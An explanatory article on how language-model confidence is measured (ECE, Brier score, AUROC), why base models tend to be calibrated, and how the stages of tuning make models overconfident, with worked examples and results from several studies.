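# Calibration lost in fine-tuning, and whether pairing a base model with its tuned version restores it

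## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities can serve as a measure of confidence in an answer. The model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

Developers build chat assistants by training a base model, which only predicts text, and then training it further into a tuned model that follows instructions. Suppose both versions answer the same few hundred multiple-choice questions and pick the same options. The base model assigns a probability of 70% to each of its choices and is right on 70% of the questions. The tuned model assigns 99% to the same choices, so it is also right on 70%. Someone who uses the tuned model's probabilities to decide which answers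 to double-check will check almost none, even though 30% are wrong. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, describe this kind of overconfidence as typical of widely deployed tuned models. An obvious remedy is to take the answers from the tuned model and the confidence from the base model. Judging whether that works requires understanding what the confidence numbers are and how researchers score them.

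### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a language model produces one number, a score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model gives the options A to D of a question scores of 2, 0.5, 0 and −0.6, and we ignore all other tokens. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 1.65, 1.00 and 0.55, which sum to 10.59. Dividing each by the sum gives A a probability of 0.70 and the others 0.16, 0.09 and 0.05. If we multiply every score by three, A is still the top option, but its probability rises to 0.99. Spreading the scores apart is enough to produce the difference between the base and tuned models in the opening case.

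The probability of a multi-token answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the question and the tokens before it. If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the answer's probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68.

### Base models and tuned models

A base model is pretrained on very large amounts of text, mostly from the web. At each position the training loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This training makes the model good at continuing text but a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to senators, an internet gambling act and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, names Bush, gives the dates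 of his two terms and stops.

Four tuning methods matter for what follows. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining loss but applies it to example responses, usually leaving the user's words out of the loss. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model $\pi$ towards responses $y$ that earn a high reward $r$:

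$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The subtracted term is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It grows as the output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, normally the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

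Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a reward model. It trains directly on preference pairs, widening the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response, each measured relative to the reference model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces people's preferences with an automatic check that gives a reward of 1 if the final number matches the correct answer or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models drop the KL penalty in RLVR. "Tuned" can refer to any of these methods, and a finished model has often gone through several. Tülu 3, for example, was trained with SFT on about a million examples, then on about a million preference pairs, then with RLVR on about ten thousand prompts.

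### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. This is a statement about groups of answers, and as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) stresses, it implies nothing about any single one. It also holds only relative to a set of questions. A model can be calibrated on trivia and badly off on medicine.

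The usual picture is the reliability diagram. Researchers sort answers into groups ("bins") by confidence and plot each group's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal and an overconfident one falls below it. The opening base model sits at (0.70, 0.70), the tuned one at (0.99, 0.70). Expected calibration error (ECE) squeezes the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each of the $M$ groups $B_m$ weighted by its share of the $N$ answers:

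$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is the sum done by hand for ten answers. The confidences are 0.20 (wrong) and 0.30 (right); 0.50 and 0.60, twice each, right once and wrong once; 0.90 twice, both right; and 0.95 twice, one right and one wrong. Three groups of equal width give:

| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
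|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 4 | 0.925 | 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.07 |

The ECE is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.07 = 0.14.

That figure depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. If all ten answers go in one group, average confidence is 0.64, accuracy is 0.60 and the ECE is only 0.04, because underconfidence in the low-confidence answers cancels overconfidence in the high-confidence ones. Very small groups tend to raise the ECE. Four answers can be 50% or 75% right but never 70%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap if its confidence in each was 70%. Real studies use hundreds or thousands of answers, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, scored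 one confidence signal on the same 842 questions and got an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen groups and 0.034 with ten, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods means little.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

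The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.2475 for the ten answers, and the single mistake made at 0.95 contributes more than a third of that. It is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

Six of those ten answers were right. A predictor that assigns a confidence of 0.60 to all ten has an ECE of zero, but it doesn't help find the four mistakes. Another predictor separates right from wrong perfectly by assigning 0.99 to each right answer and 0.95 to each wrong one. Its average confidence is 0.974 against an accuracy of 0.60, which gives an ECE of 0.374.

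The constant predictor lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant predictor scores 0.5, the same as chance, and the overconfident ranker scores a perfect 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so raising them all by the same amount doesn't change it.

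Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider ranking less useful than calibration in deployment. That seems a little harsh. If an overconfident model gives 0.99 to right answers and 0.95 to wrong ones, anyone with some marked answers can repair it by relabelling those scores as "right" and "wrong", but no relabelling can extract information from a model that gives every answer the same score. A tuned model whose scores are merely too high is therefore much easier to repair than one that has lost its ranking.

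The Brier score reflects both properties. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the standard way of splitting it to Murphy in 1973:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and it is higher when the groups separate right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty is $a(1-a)$ for overall accuracy $a$, and depends only on how often the answers are right. In the worked example, the score is $0.026 - 0.015 + 0.24 = 0.251$, which differs slightly from the directly calculated score because confidences vary within each group. The constant predictor, which gives no information about which answers are right, scores 0.24. The ten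 varied confidences do slightly worse because their miscalibration adds more to the score than their resolution subtracts.

### Three readings of confidence

So far "the model's confidence" has meant a token probability. That works for multiple choice, where one letter stands for the whole answer, but it is harder to apply to free text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but the model spreads its probability over all the wordings. The product of the token probabilities also shrinks with every extra token, so researchers average over the tokens instead. Tan and colleagues use the ordinary mean, while Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean.

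Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes out. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to add statements such as "90% confidence" to its answers. Later studies mostly ask for a number in the prompt instead.

To measure answer agreement, a researcher samples many responses to one question, groups them by meaning and takes the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If seven of ten responses give "Paris" as the answer, the confidence is 0.7.

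These readings can differ widely for the same model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Tan and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.453 from token probabilities and 0.269 from stated confidence. Semantic entropy, which is related to answer agreement and measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning, gave 0.493. On TriviaQA, stated confidence had no advantage (0.177, against 0.173 for token probabilities). Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, had found that stated confidence was often better calibrated in models tuned with RLHF, but they compared it with "conditional probabilities" estimated from ten samples per question, which are a measure of answer agreement.

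A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence poorly separates right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions and found an ECE of 0.037 for stated confidence and 0.070 for answer agreement. Yet agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%, much as the constant predictor does.

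Each measure of confidence also varies with the prompt. Kim and Kang took answers from five tuned models on four datasets and computed their token probabilities, changing only the text that came before each answer. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change alone reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE. Stated confidence is just as sensitive to how it is requested. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, about seven in eight replies were 90 or higher, and these numbers barely correlated (0.13) with the verbal labels the same models chose under another prompt.

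A result for one meaning of calibration may not hold for another. For example, the claim that base models are calibrated might be true of the probabilities they assign to answer letters in multiple-choice questions but false of the confidence they state in writing.

### Temperature scaling with labelled data

Overconfidence has a cheap standard repair, and it involves no second model. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number $T$ before the softmax:

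$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a $T$ below 1 makes them less even. The largest score stays the largest, so the top answer and the accuracy don't change. For the tripled scores in the earlier example, $T = 3$ brings 0.99 back to 0.70. Researchers don't know the right $T$ beforehand, so they take questions with known answers that the model did not train on and choose the $T$ that minimises the average of $-\log p$ for the correct answers.

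Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling. Tan and colleagues report that it reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions from 0.453 to 0.046, far below any of the values above that were measured without it. To be useful, pairing with a base model has to either beat temperature scaling or help in cases where temperature scaling can't be used.

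Temperature scaling must be fitted on questions with known answers, and it assumes that future questions will resemble them. A single global $T$ also cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one with identical scores. No temperature can change a probability reported as exactly 1.00, either. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* describes a system, Jev, that returns probabilities rounded to two decimals, with exactly 1.00 on one option for about three quarters of its answers.

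### What a combined system has to deliver

A system that pairs the two models should give answers that are as accurate and as responsive to the user's question as the tuned model's. Serving the base model alone would fail this requirement because it tends to keep writing past the answer. Each answer should also come with a confidence that a user can act on. Low ECE isn't enough for this, since a system that is right 60% of the time could achieve it by reporting 60% confidence on every answer. Confidence must also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

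The confidence must also refer to the answer the user sees. On a disagreement example, a question where the base model and the tuned model prefer different answers, the base model might give 70% to its own answer, which the user never sees, and only 10% to the tuned model's answer. That low probability could be justified, or the base model could be wrong about a question that the tuned model gets right. We can only find out which is more common by checking accuracy on such questions.

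## Why are base models calibrated at all?

Using a base model's confidence to correct its tuned version makes sense only if the base model is well calibrated. Developers train base models only to predict text, which doesn't guarantee calibration. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the probabilities from T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated on question answering. But in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The training loss helps explain why.

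### The loss is lowest at the true frequency

Suppose a certain kind of question comes up many times in the training text, followed by answer A in 70% of cases and answer B in 30%. The model can't tell these cases apart, so it gives A the same probability $q$ every time. Its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, is zero at $q = 0.7$, which is where the loss is lowest:

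| Probability given to A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 1.389 |

If a model is overconfident and gives A a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.70, its loss falls by about 0.35 each time the answer is A but rises by 3.4 each time the answer is B.

The log loss, like the Brier score, is therefore a strictly proper scoring rule (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Some reasonable-looking scores aren't proper. If the model were scored by the probability it gave to the correct answer, its average score would be $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$. That is highest at $q = 1$, so the model would do best by putting all its probability on A.

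The argument works for any number of options. The average log loss equals the entropy of the true frequencies plus the KL divergence between those frequencies and the model's probabilities. The model can't change the entropy, and the divergence is zero only when the probabilities match the frequencies. On multiple-choice questions, the whole answer is a single token (A, B, C or D), so pretraining pushes the model's confidence directly towards how often it is right.

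### Calibration without a perfect model

A model can be calibrated while far from perfect, which matters because no training run reaches the lowest possible loss and most questions don't appear thousands of times. Suppose "yes" is right on only 60% of the questions where a model gives it 70%. Changing 70% to 60% on all of these questions would lower the average loss on them from 0.696 to 0.673, and the model wouldn't have to learn anything new about any single question.

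Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a predictor of yes-or-no outcomes is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule that replaces each reported probability with another can lower a strictly proper loss. If the predictor is calibrated, "yes" is right in a fraction $v$ of the cases where it reports $v$, and because the loss is proper, $v$ is already the best report for those cases. If it isn't calibrated, some reported probabilities differ from the actual frequencies, and replacing them with those frequencies lowers the loss.

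Minimising a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration, though, because some models can't express the relabelling they need. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression. Points of class 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and an equal number of class 1 points are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true chance of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its probabilities keep rising between −1 and 1, where the true chance is flat. A deep network, by contrast, can carry out a simple relabelling with a few extra layers, so if one would noticeably lower the loss, a well-trained network has probably learned it already. This last step is a heuristic argument about training.

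The improvement also has to show up on new data. Image classifiers like those Guo and colleagues found overconfident were trained repeatedly on small datasets, and their developers often kept training while the loss on new images rose, as long as accuracy improved. Language models typically see much of their training text only once, and developers watch the loss on held-out text. Nakkiran and colleagues think these differences explain why base language models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers.

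In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a weaker conclusion with a simpler argument. They compare the share of real text that the model gives a probability above some threshold with the share of the model's own output above that threshold. Suppose these are 50% and 40%. Scaling up every probability above the threshold would then lower the loss, so if no such scaling can lower the loss, the shares must be equal. The argument applies to whole documents as well as single tokens. But equal shares at one threshold is a much looser requirement than a low ECE.

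### Multiple choice and self-evaluation

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The prompt labelled the answer options with letters, and the model had to choose one. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. It was much worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full, because that option's probability was then spread over different wordings.

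Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and including solved examples in the prompt didn't fix this. A model can evidently be good at comparing the listed options but worse at judging whether any of them is right.

To test that second ability, the researchers showed the model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They took the probability it assigned to "True", which they call P(True), as its confidence. On answers taken from multiple-choice questions, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

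The models were worse at judging whether their own free-text answers were true. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, although the examples improved discrimination less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers. Models of every size classified answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are more plausible.

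### From tokens to whole answers

P(True) turns a free-text answer back into a one-token question. Nakkiran and colleagues ask whether a base model's ordinary output is already calibrated at the level of meaning, without any such question. They use a function $B$ that assigns every possible response $z$ to a group with the same meaning. The probability of group $k$ for question $x$ is the sum over all its wordings:

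$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

If "Paris" has a probability of 0.40, "It's Paris" 0.20 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.10, the group has a total probability of 0.70. The confidence $c$ is the probability of the largest group. Answer agreement estimates $c$ from samples.

Pretraining never involves these groups, so it isn't obvious why $c$ should match accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues give a three-step argument that it should, but they fully prove only the first step.

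That step extends the relabelling argument to groups of strings. We can adjust the model by multiplying the probability of every response in the largest group by $e^{\tau(c)}$, where $\tau$ is any function of the confidence $c$ with values between −1 and 1, and then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1. The theorem is that confidence in the largest group is perfectly calibrated if and only if no choice of $\tau$ lowers the expected loss.

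To see what such an adjustment does, suppose that the top group is right on only 60% of the questions where $c = 0.70$. Multiplying its responses by 0.643 and rescaling brings $c$ down to 0.60. Wordings within a group keep their relative probabilities, so the change in loss is the same as in the yes-or-no case, a saving of 0.023 per question. The general proof looks at the slope of the loss as the adjustment is switched on:

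$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,\bigl(c - \mathbf{1}\{\text{top group is right}\}\bigr)\bigr]$$

This slope is zero for every $\tau$ exactly when accuracy equals $c$ at each level of confidence. The log loss is convex in the log-probabilities being adjusted, so if the slope is zero at the start, no larger adjustment can reduce the loss.

The next step is a conjecture that pretraining makes every such improvement the model could easily learn. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives this some support by proving a similar result for simpler predictors. It shows that, at suitable sizes, networks whose loss is close to the minimum for their size are also close to calibrated, even within subgroups of the data. But training might not find a network with loss that low.

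It remains to say when the adjustment is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to change the probability of its very first token. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the adjusted probability of the next token $z_i$ is proportional to

$$p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \times \bigl[\,1 + (e^{\tau(c)} - 1)\, g_i\,\bigr]$$

where $g_i$ is the chance that the response will end up in the top group if it continues with $z_i$. In the example, a first token that always leads to "Paris" has its probability multiplied by 0.643. One that leads there 60% of the time has it multiplied by 0.786, and one that never does keeps its original weight. The probabilities are then rescaled.

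The adjustment is therefore simple for a model that can already predict its own answers. The researchers prove that a small circuit added to such a model could compute the adjustment. They don't prove that training would find that circuit, so they only partly establish that such a model can easily learn the adjustment.

The condition is that the model can predict its own answers before it starts writing. If it would answer "Paris" in about 70% of its responses when asked for the capital of France, it has to be able to predict that percentage, even if it can't determine whether the answer is correct. That should be possible for a question it answers directly, and much harder for one that first requires a long written calculation.

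### Tests on open questions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. These included evaluations of tuned models and of answers with written reasoning, for which the theory doesn't predict calibration. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (difficult factual questions). Each prompt contained five solved examples, and the model produced 50 responses to each question. The researchers mostly used simple text matching to compare final answers in mathematics, and used another language model to judge which responses to factual questions meant the same thing.

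Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a full sentence. On the competition mathematics questions, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had errors between 0.017 and 0.031 in both styles, measured with a smoothed version of ECE. Sentence answers were about as well calibrated as single words even though their prompts encouraged varied wording. There would be little reason to expect this if calibration existed only at the level of tokens.

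These results depend on how the judge groups answers. Measured confidence falls if the judge wrongly splits one answer into two groups, and rises if it merges different answers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns about such errors. They are less of a concern for the mathematics results, where most answers could be compared directly.

Model size made little difference to calibration. Even models with under a billion parameters were usually well calibrated, and more accurate base models didn't have noticeably lower calibration errors. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration clearly improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of option letters. Choosing a letter requires the model to connect it with the right option, and smaller models may be worse at that.

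The researchers also tested the condition about self-prediction. They took Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and gave each a small adapter, a set of added weights trained while the original model stays fixed. For each GSM8K training question, they sampled 50 responses from the base model, kept only the final answers, and trained the adapter to produce those answers from the question alone. Training didn't use GSM8K's answer key, so an adapter could score well by reproducing the base model's mistakes in the right proportions. They then measured the KL divergence between the adapter's answers and the base model's on 2,000 held-out questions.

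Where the adapter could predict the answers well, the base model also tended to be well calibrated. The poor predictions and large calibration errors came mostly from responses with written reasoning, but also from one direct-answer case, in which the 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote full sentences. The theory predicts this pattern, and the direct-answer case suggests that size can matter when a model is too small to predict its own answer. But the test has only fifteen points, all from one model family and one set of questions. Written reasoning also differs from direct answers in many ways besides predictability, so the correlation can't show that predictability causes good calibration.

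### The top answer and all the others

All of this concerns only the model's top answer. Suppose a model always gives its first, second and third choices 60%, 30% and 10%, but they are right 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. Its confidence in the top answer is perfectly calibrated, but its other two probabilities are each off by 20 percentage points. Full calibration also requires those probabilities to be correct: among all questions where the model gives the same set of probabilities, each answer must be right as often as its probability indicates.

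Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect base models to be fully calibrated in general. To correct its confidence in the top answer, a model needs an adjustment that depends only on that confidence. To correct its confidence in every answer, it needs a separate adjustment for each group of answers, and each adjustment may depend on the whole distribution. When there are many possible answers, a model can't learn all these adjustments from a realistic amount of data, so the claim that pretraining leaves no easy improvement unused no longer applies. Full calibration also becomes impractical to measure.

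The multiple-choice evidence covers more than the top answer. Kadavath and colleagues included the probabilities of all the options, right and wrong, in their calibration charts, and the largest models still did well. They used only the top option for their ECE figures, which gave larger errors. Charts that include all the options still don't test full calibration, because they pool options that have similar probabilities. An underrated second choice on one question can therefore cancel an overrated one on another.

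When the tuned model gives an answer that the base model ranks second or third, as can happen in disagreement examples, the theory doesn't cover the base model's probability for that answer. That probability may still be useful, but good calibration on top answers isn't evidence that it will be.

### Training text and truth

The theory assumes that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text. No base model is pretrained only on trivia, so Nakkiran and colleagues treat each set of questions as a recognisable part of a very large mixture. A model can be calibrated on each part if it can tell the parts apart. If it can't, overconfidence on one part may cancel out underconfidence on another. For example, a model might see ten ordinary questions for every trick question and answer them all with 80% confidence. If it is right on 85% of the ordinary ones and 30% of the trick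 ones, it is perfectly calibrated on the mixture but badly overconfident on the trick questions.

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that base models might well be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Yet Kadavath and colleagues had found their large models well calibrated on it when the options were listed with letters. The two don't strictly conflict, since the theory allows for good calibration here without guaranteeing it, and seeing the correct answer among the options may make these questions much easier. But the good result may not carry over to free-text answers.

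Long outputs depart from the training distribution in another way. During pretraining, a model predicts each token from real text, but in use it predicts from text it has written itself, including any mistakes. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models continue Wikipedia passages, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared the models' average uncertainty per token with their loss on human-written continuations. The two should be equal in a calibrated model, but the uncertainty was higher, and the gap grew as the text got longer. Larger models did little better on prose. At the rate Cao and colleagues consider typical, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. Calibration on short answers is therefore weak evidence of calibration on a page of free text.

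Even on familiar questions, a base model is trained to predict what people write. If 70% of the texts that answer a question repeat the same misconception, the model minimizes its log loss by giving that misconception a probability of 70%. Its most likely answer is then wrong, even though the probability matches the text. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't separate "the truth" from "what humans say". For most trivia and school mathematics, what people write is largely true, which is probably one reason base models look so well calibrated on them.

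A calibrated model can produce many false statements even when its training text contains none. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove this for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from anything else it has learned. Kalai and colleagues later estimated that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model with no information about someone's birthday can do no better than give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. If it has to name one, it will almost always be wrong, but its confidence of 0.3% will be accurate.

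## How much calibration does tuning remove, and which kinds of tuning do it?

The best-known evidence that tuning harms calibration is a pair of charts in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023), which compare GPT-4 before and after tuning. On part of MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, the base model had an ECE of 0.007 and the tuned model 0.074, about ten times as high. The tuned model's chart is labelled "ppo", a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF. Tuning did, however, greatly improve accuracy on TruthfulQA.

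The charts include the probabilities of all four options, while most later studies count only the option the model chose. Including all four makes the tuned model's error look smaller. The tuned model in the opening example gives 99% to its choice and is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is 0.29 if we count only that choice. The other three options get about 0.3% each. If each of them is right 10% of the time, a quarter of all the probabilities are 0.29 too high and three quarters are about 0.097 too low, which gives an ECE of about 0.145, half as large. If GPT-4's errors followed this pattern and OpenAI computed the ECE from the same points as the chart, GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 would be about 0.15 when counting only the chosen option.

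OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4's base model, so outside researchers can't repeat the test. Most of what they know about the effect of tuning comes from open models.

### Seven pairs of open models

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2026) compared seven base models with their developers' tuned versions on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question.

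| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Base ECE | Tuned ECE | Tuned accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
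| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

Tuning raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others, by three percentage points at most. But every model's ECE rose at least fivefold, and Gemma-3-4B's rose about thirtyfold.

The last column is a rough estimate of each tuned model's average confidence, calculated by adding its accuracy to its ECE. This works because ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy when a model is overconfident in every confidence group. If the model is underconfident in some groups, the estimate is too high. By this estimate, the three larger Gemma models were all 93% to 96% confident, although their accuracy ranged from 30% to 48%. Their ECE falls from 0.64 to 0.48 as they get bigger because the bigger models get more answers right, not because they are less confident.

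These errors are close to the worst possible. The tuned Gemma-3-12B had an ECE of 0.53. If it had given 100% confidence to every answer, its ECE would have been one minus its accuracy, or 0.60.

Direct measurements show the same effect. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the average confidence of the three larger Gemma models rose from around 40% before tuning to over 90% after it. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B seems less confident. It got 29.1% of the GPQA questions right with an ECE of 0.320, which suggests an average confidence of about 61%.

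Comparing the first and last versions of a model can show how much calibration it lost, but not which stage of training caused the loss. Developers usually combine several kinds of alignment training after pretraining, and Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" for any of them. They write that the loss appears to be "an inherent side effect of current instruction tuning methods", but that claim is broader than their results can support.

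### One stage at a time

To separate the effects of the tuning stages, researchers need a copy of the model from the end of each stage. For *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) made their own copies from LLaMA-7B, a base model. They applied SFT on instructions and responses for three epochs (passes through the data), then RLHF.

They measured ECE on three single-token prediction tasks: the next token of ordinary text, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and the letter of the correct option on MMLU.

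SFT generally made calibration worse, but how much worse depended on the data. Alpaca did more harm than OpenAssistant when the researchers used equal amounts of each. Alpaca contains 52,000 instructions with responses, which a GPT model generated starting from 175 human-written tasks. Thousands of volunteers wrote the conversations in OpenAssistant. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, perhaps because it had become better at following instructions, but its ECE rose quickly in later epochs.

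Zhu and colleagues suspect that OpenAssistant harms calibration less because it is more varied. When they mapped the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed tight clusters and OpenAssistant's were more spread out. But the datasets also differ in who wrote them, so we can't tell from this comparison whether variety or human authorship made the difference.

The training method also affected calibration. Models trained with LoRA, a kind of small adapter, stayed better calibrated on all three tasks, and additional epochs often raised their expected calibration error (ECE) by only about 0.001.

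RLHF then did no significant further damage, even after three epochs, but this is limited evidence that RLHF preserves calibration. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA for this stage, and their own SFT experiments had shown that LoRA limits the loss of calibration. They also started from a model already trained for three epochs on Alpaca, the more harmful dataset. RLHF might have done more harm if it had updated all the weights of a better calibrated model. The preferences also came from GPT-4's rankings of responses rather than from people.

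Olmo 2, a fully open model, allows a similar comparison without any new training, because its developers published versions from the end of each stage. Tan and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on TriviaQA and computed ECE from three measures of confidence:

| Measure of confidence | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
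| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

Measured by token probability, calibration got worse at every stage of tuning, from the base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The SFT model already had about three quarters of the final calibration error. DPO then added 0.033 and RLVR added 0.016.

The other two measures improved at every stage. The final model has the worst token probabilities of the three versions but the best stated confidence. Tan and colleagues attribute the earlier versions' poor stated confidence to weaker instruction-following. A model that doesn't properly follow a request to rate its answer is unlikely to give a useful rating.

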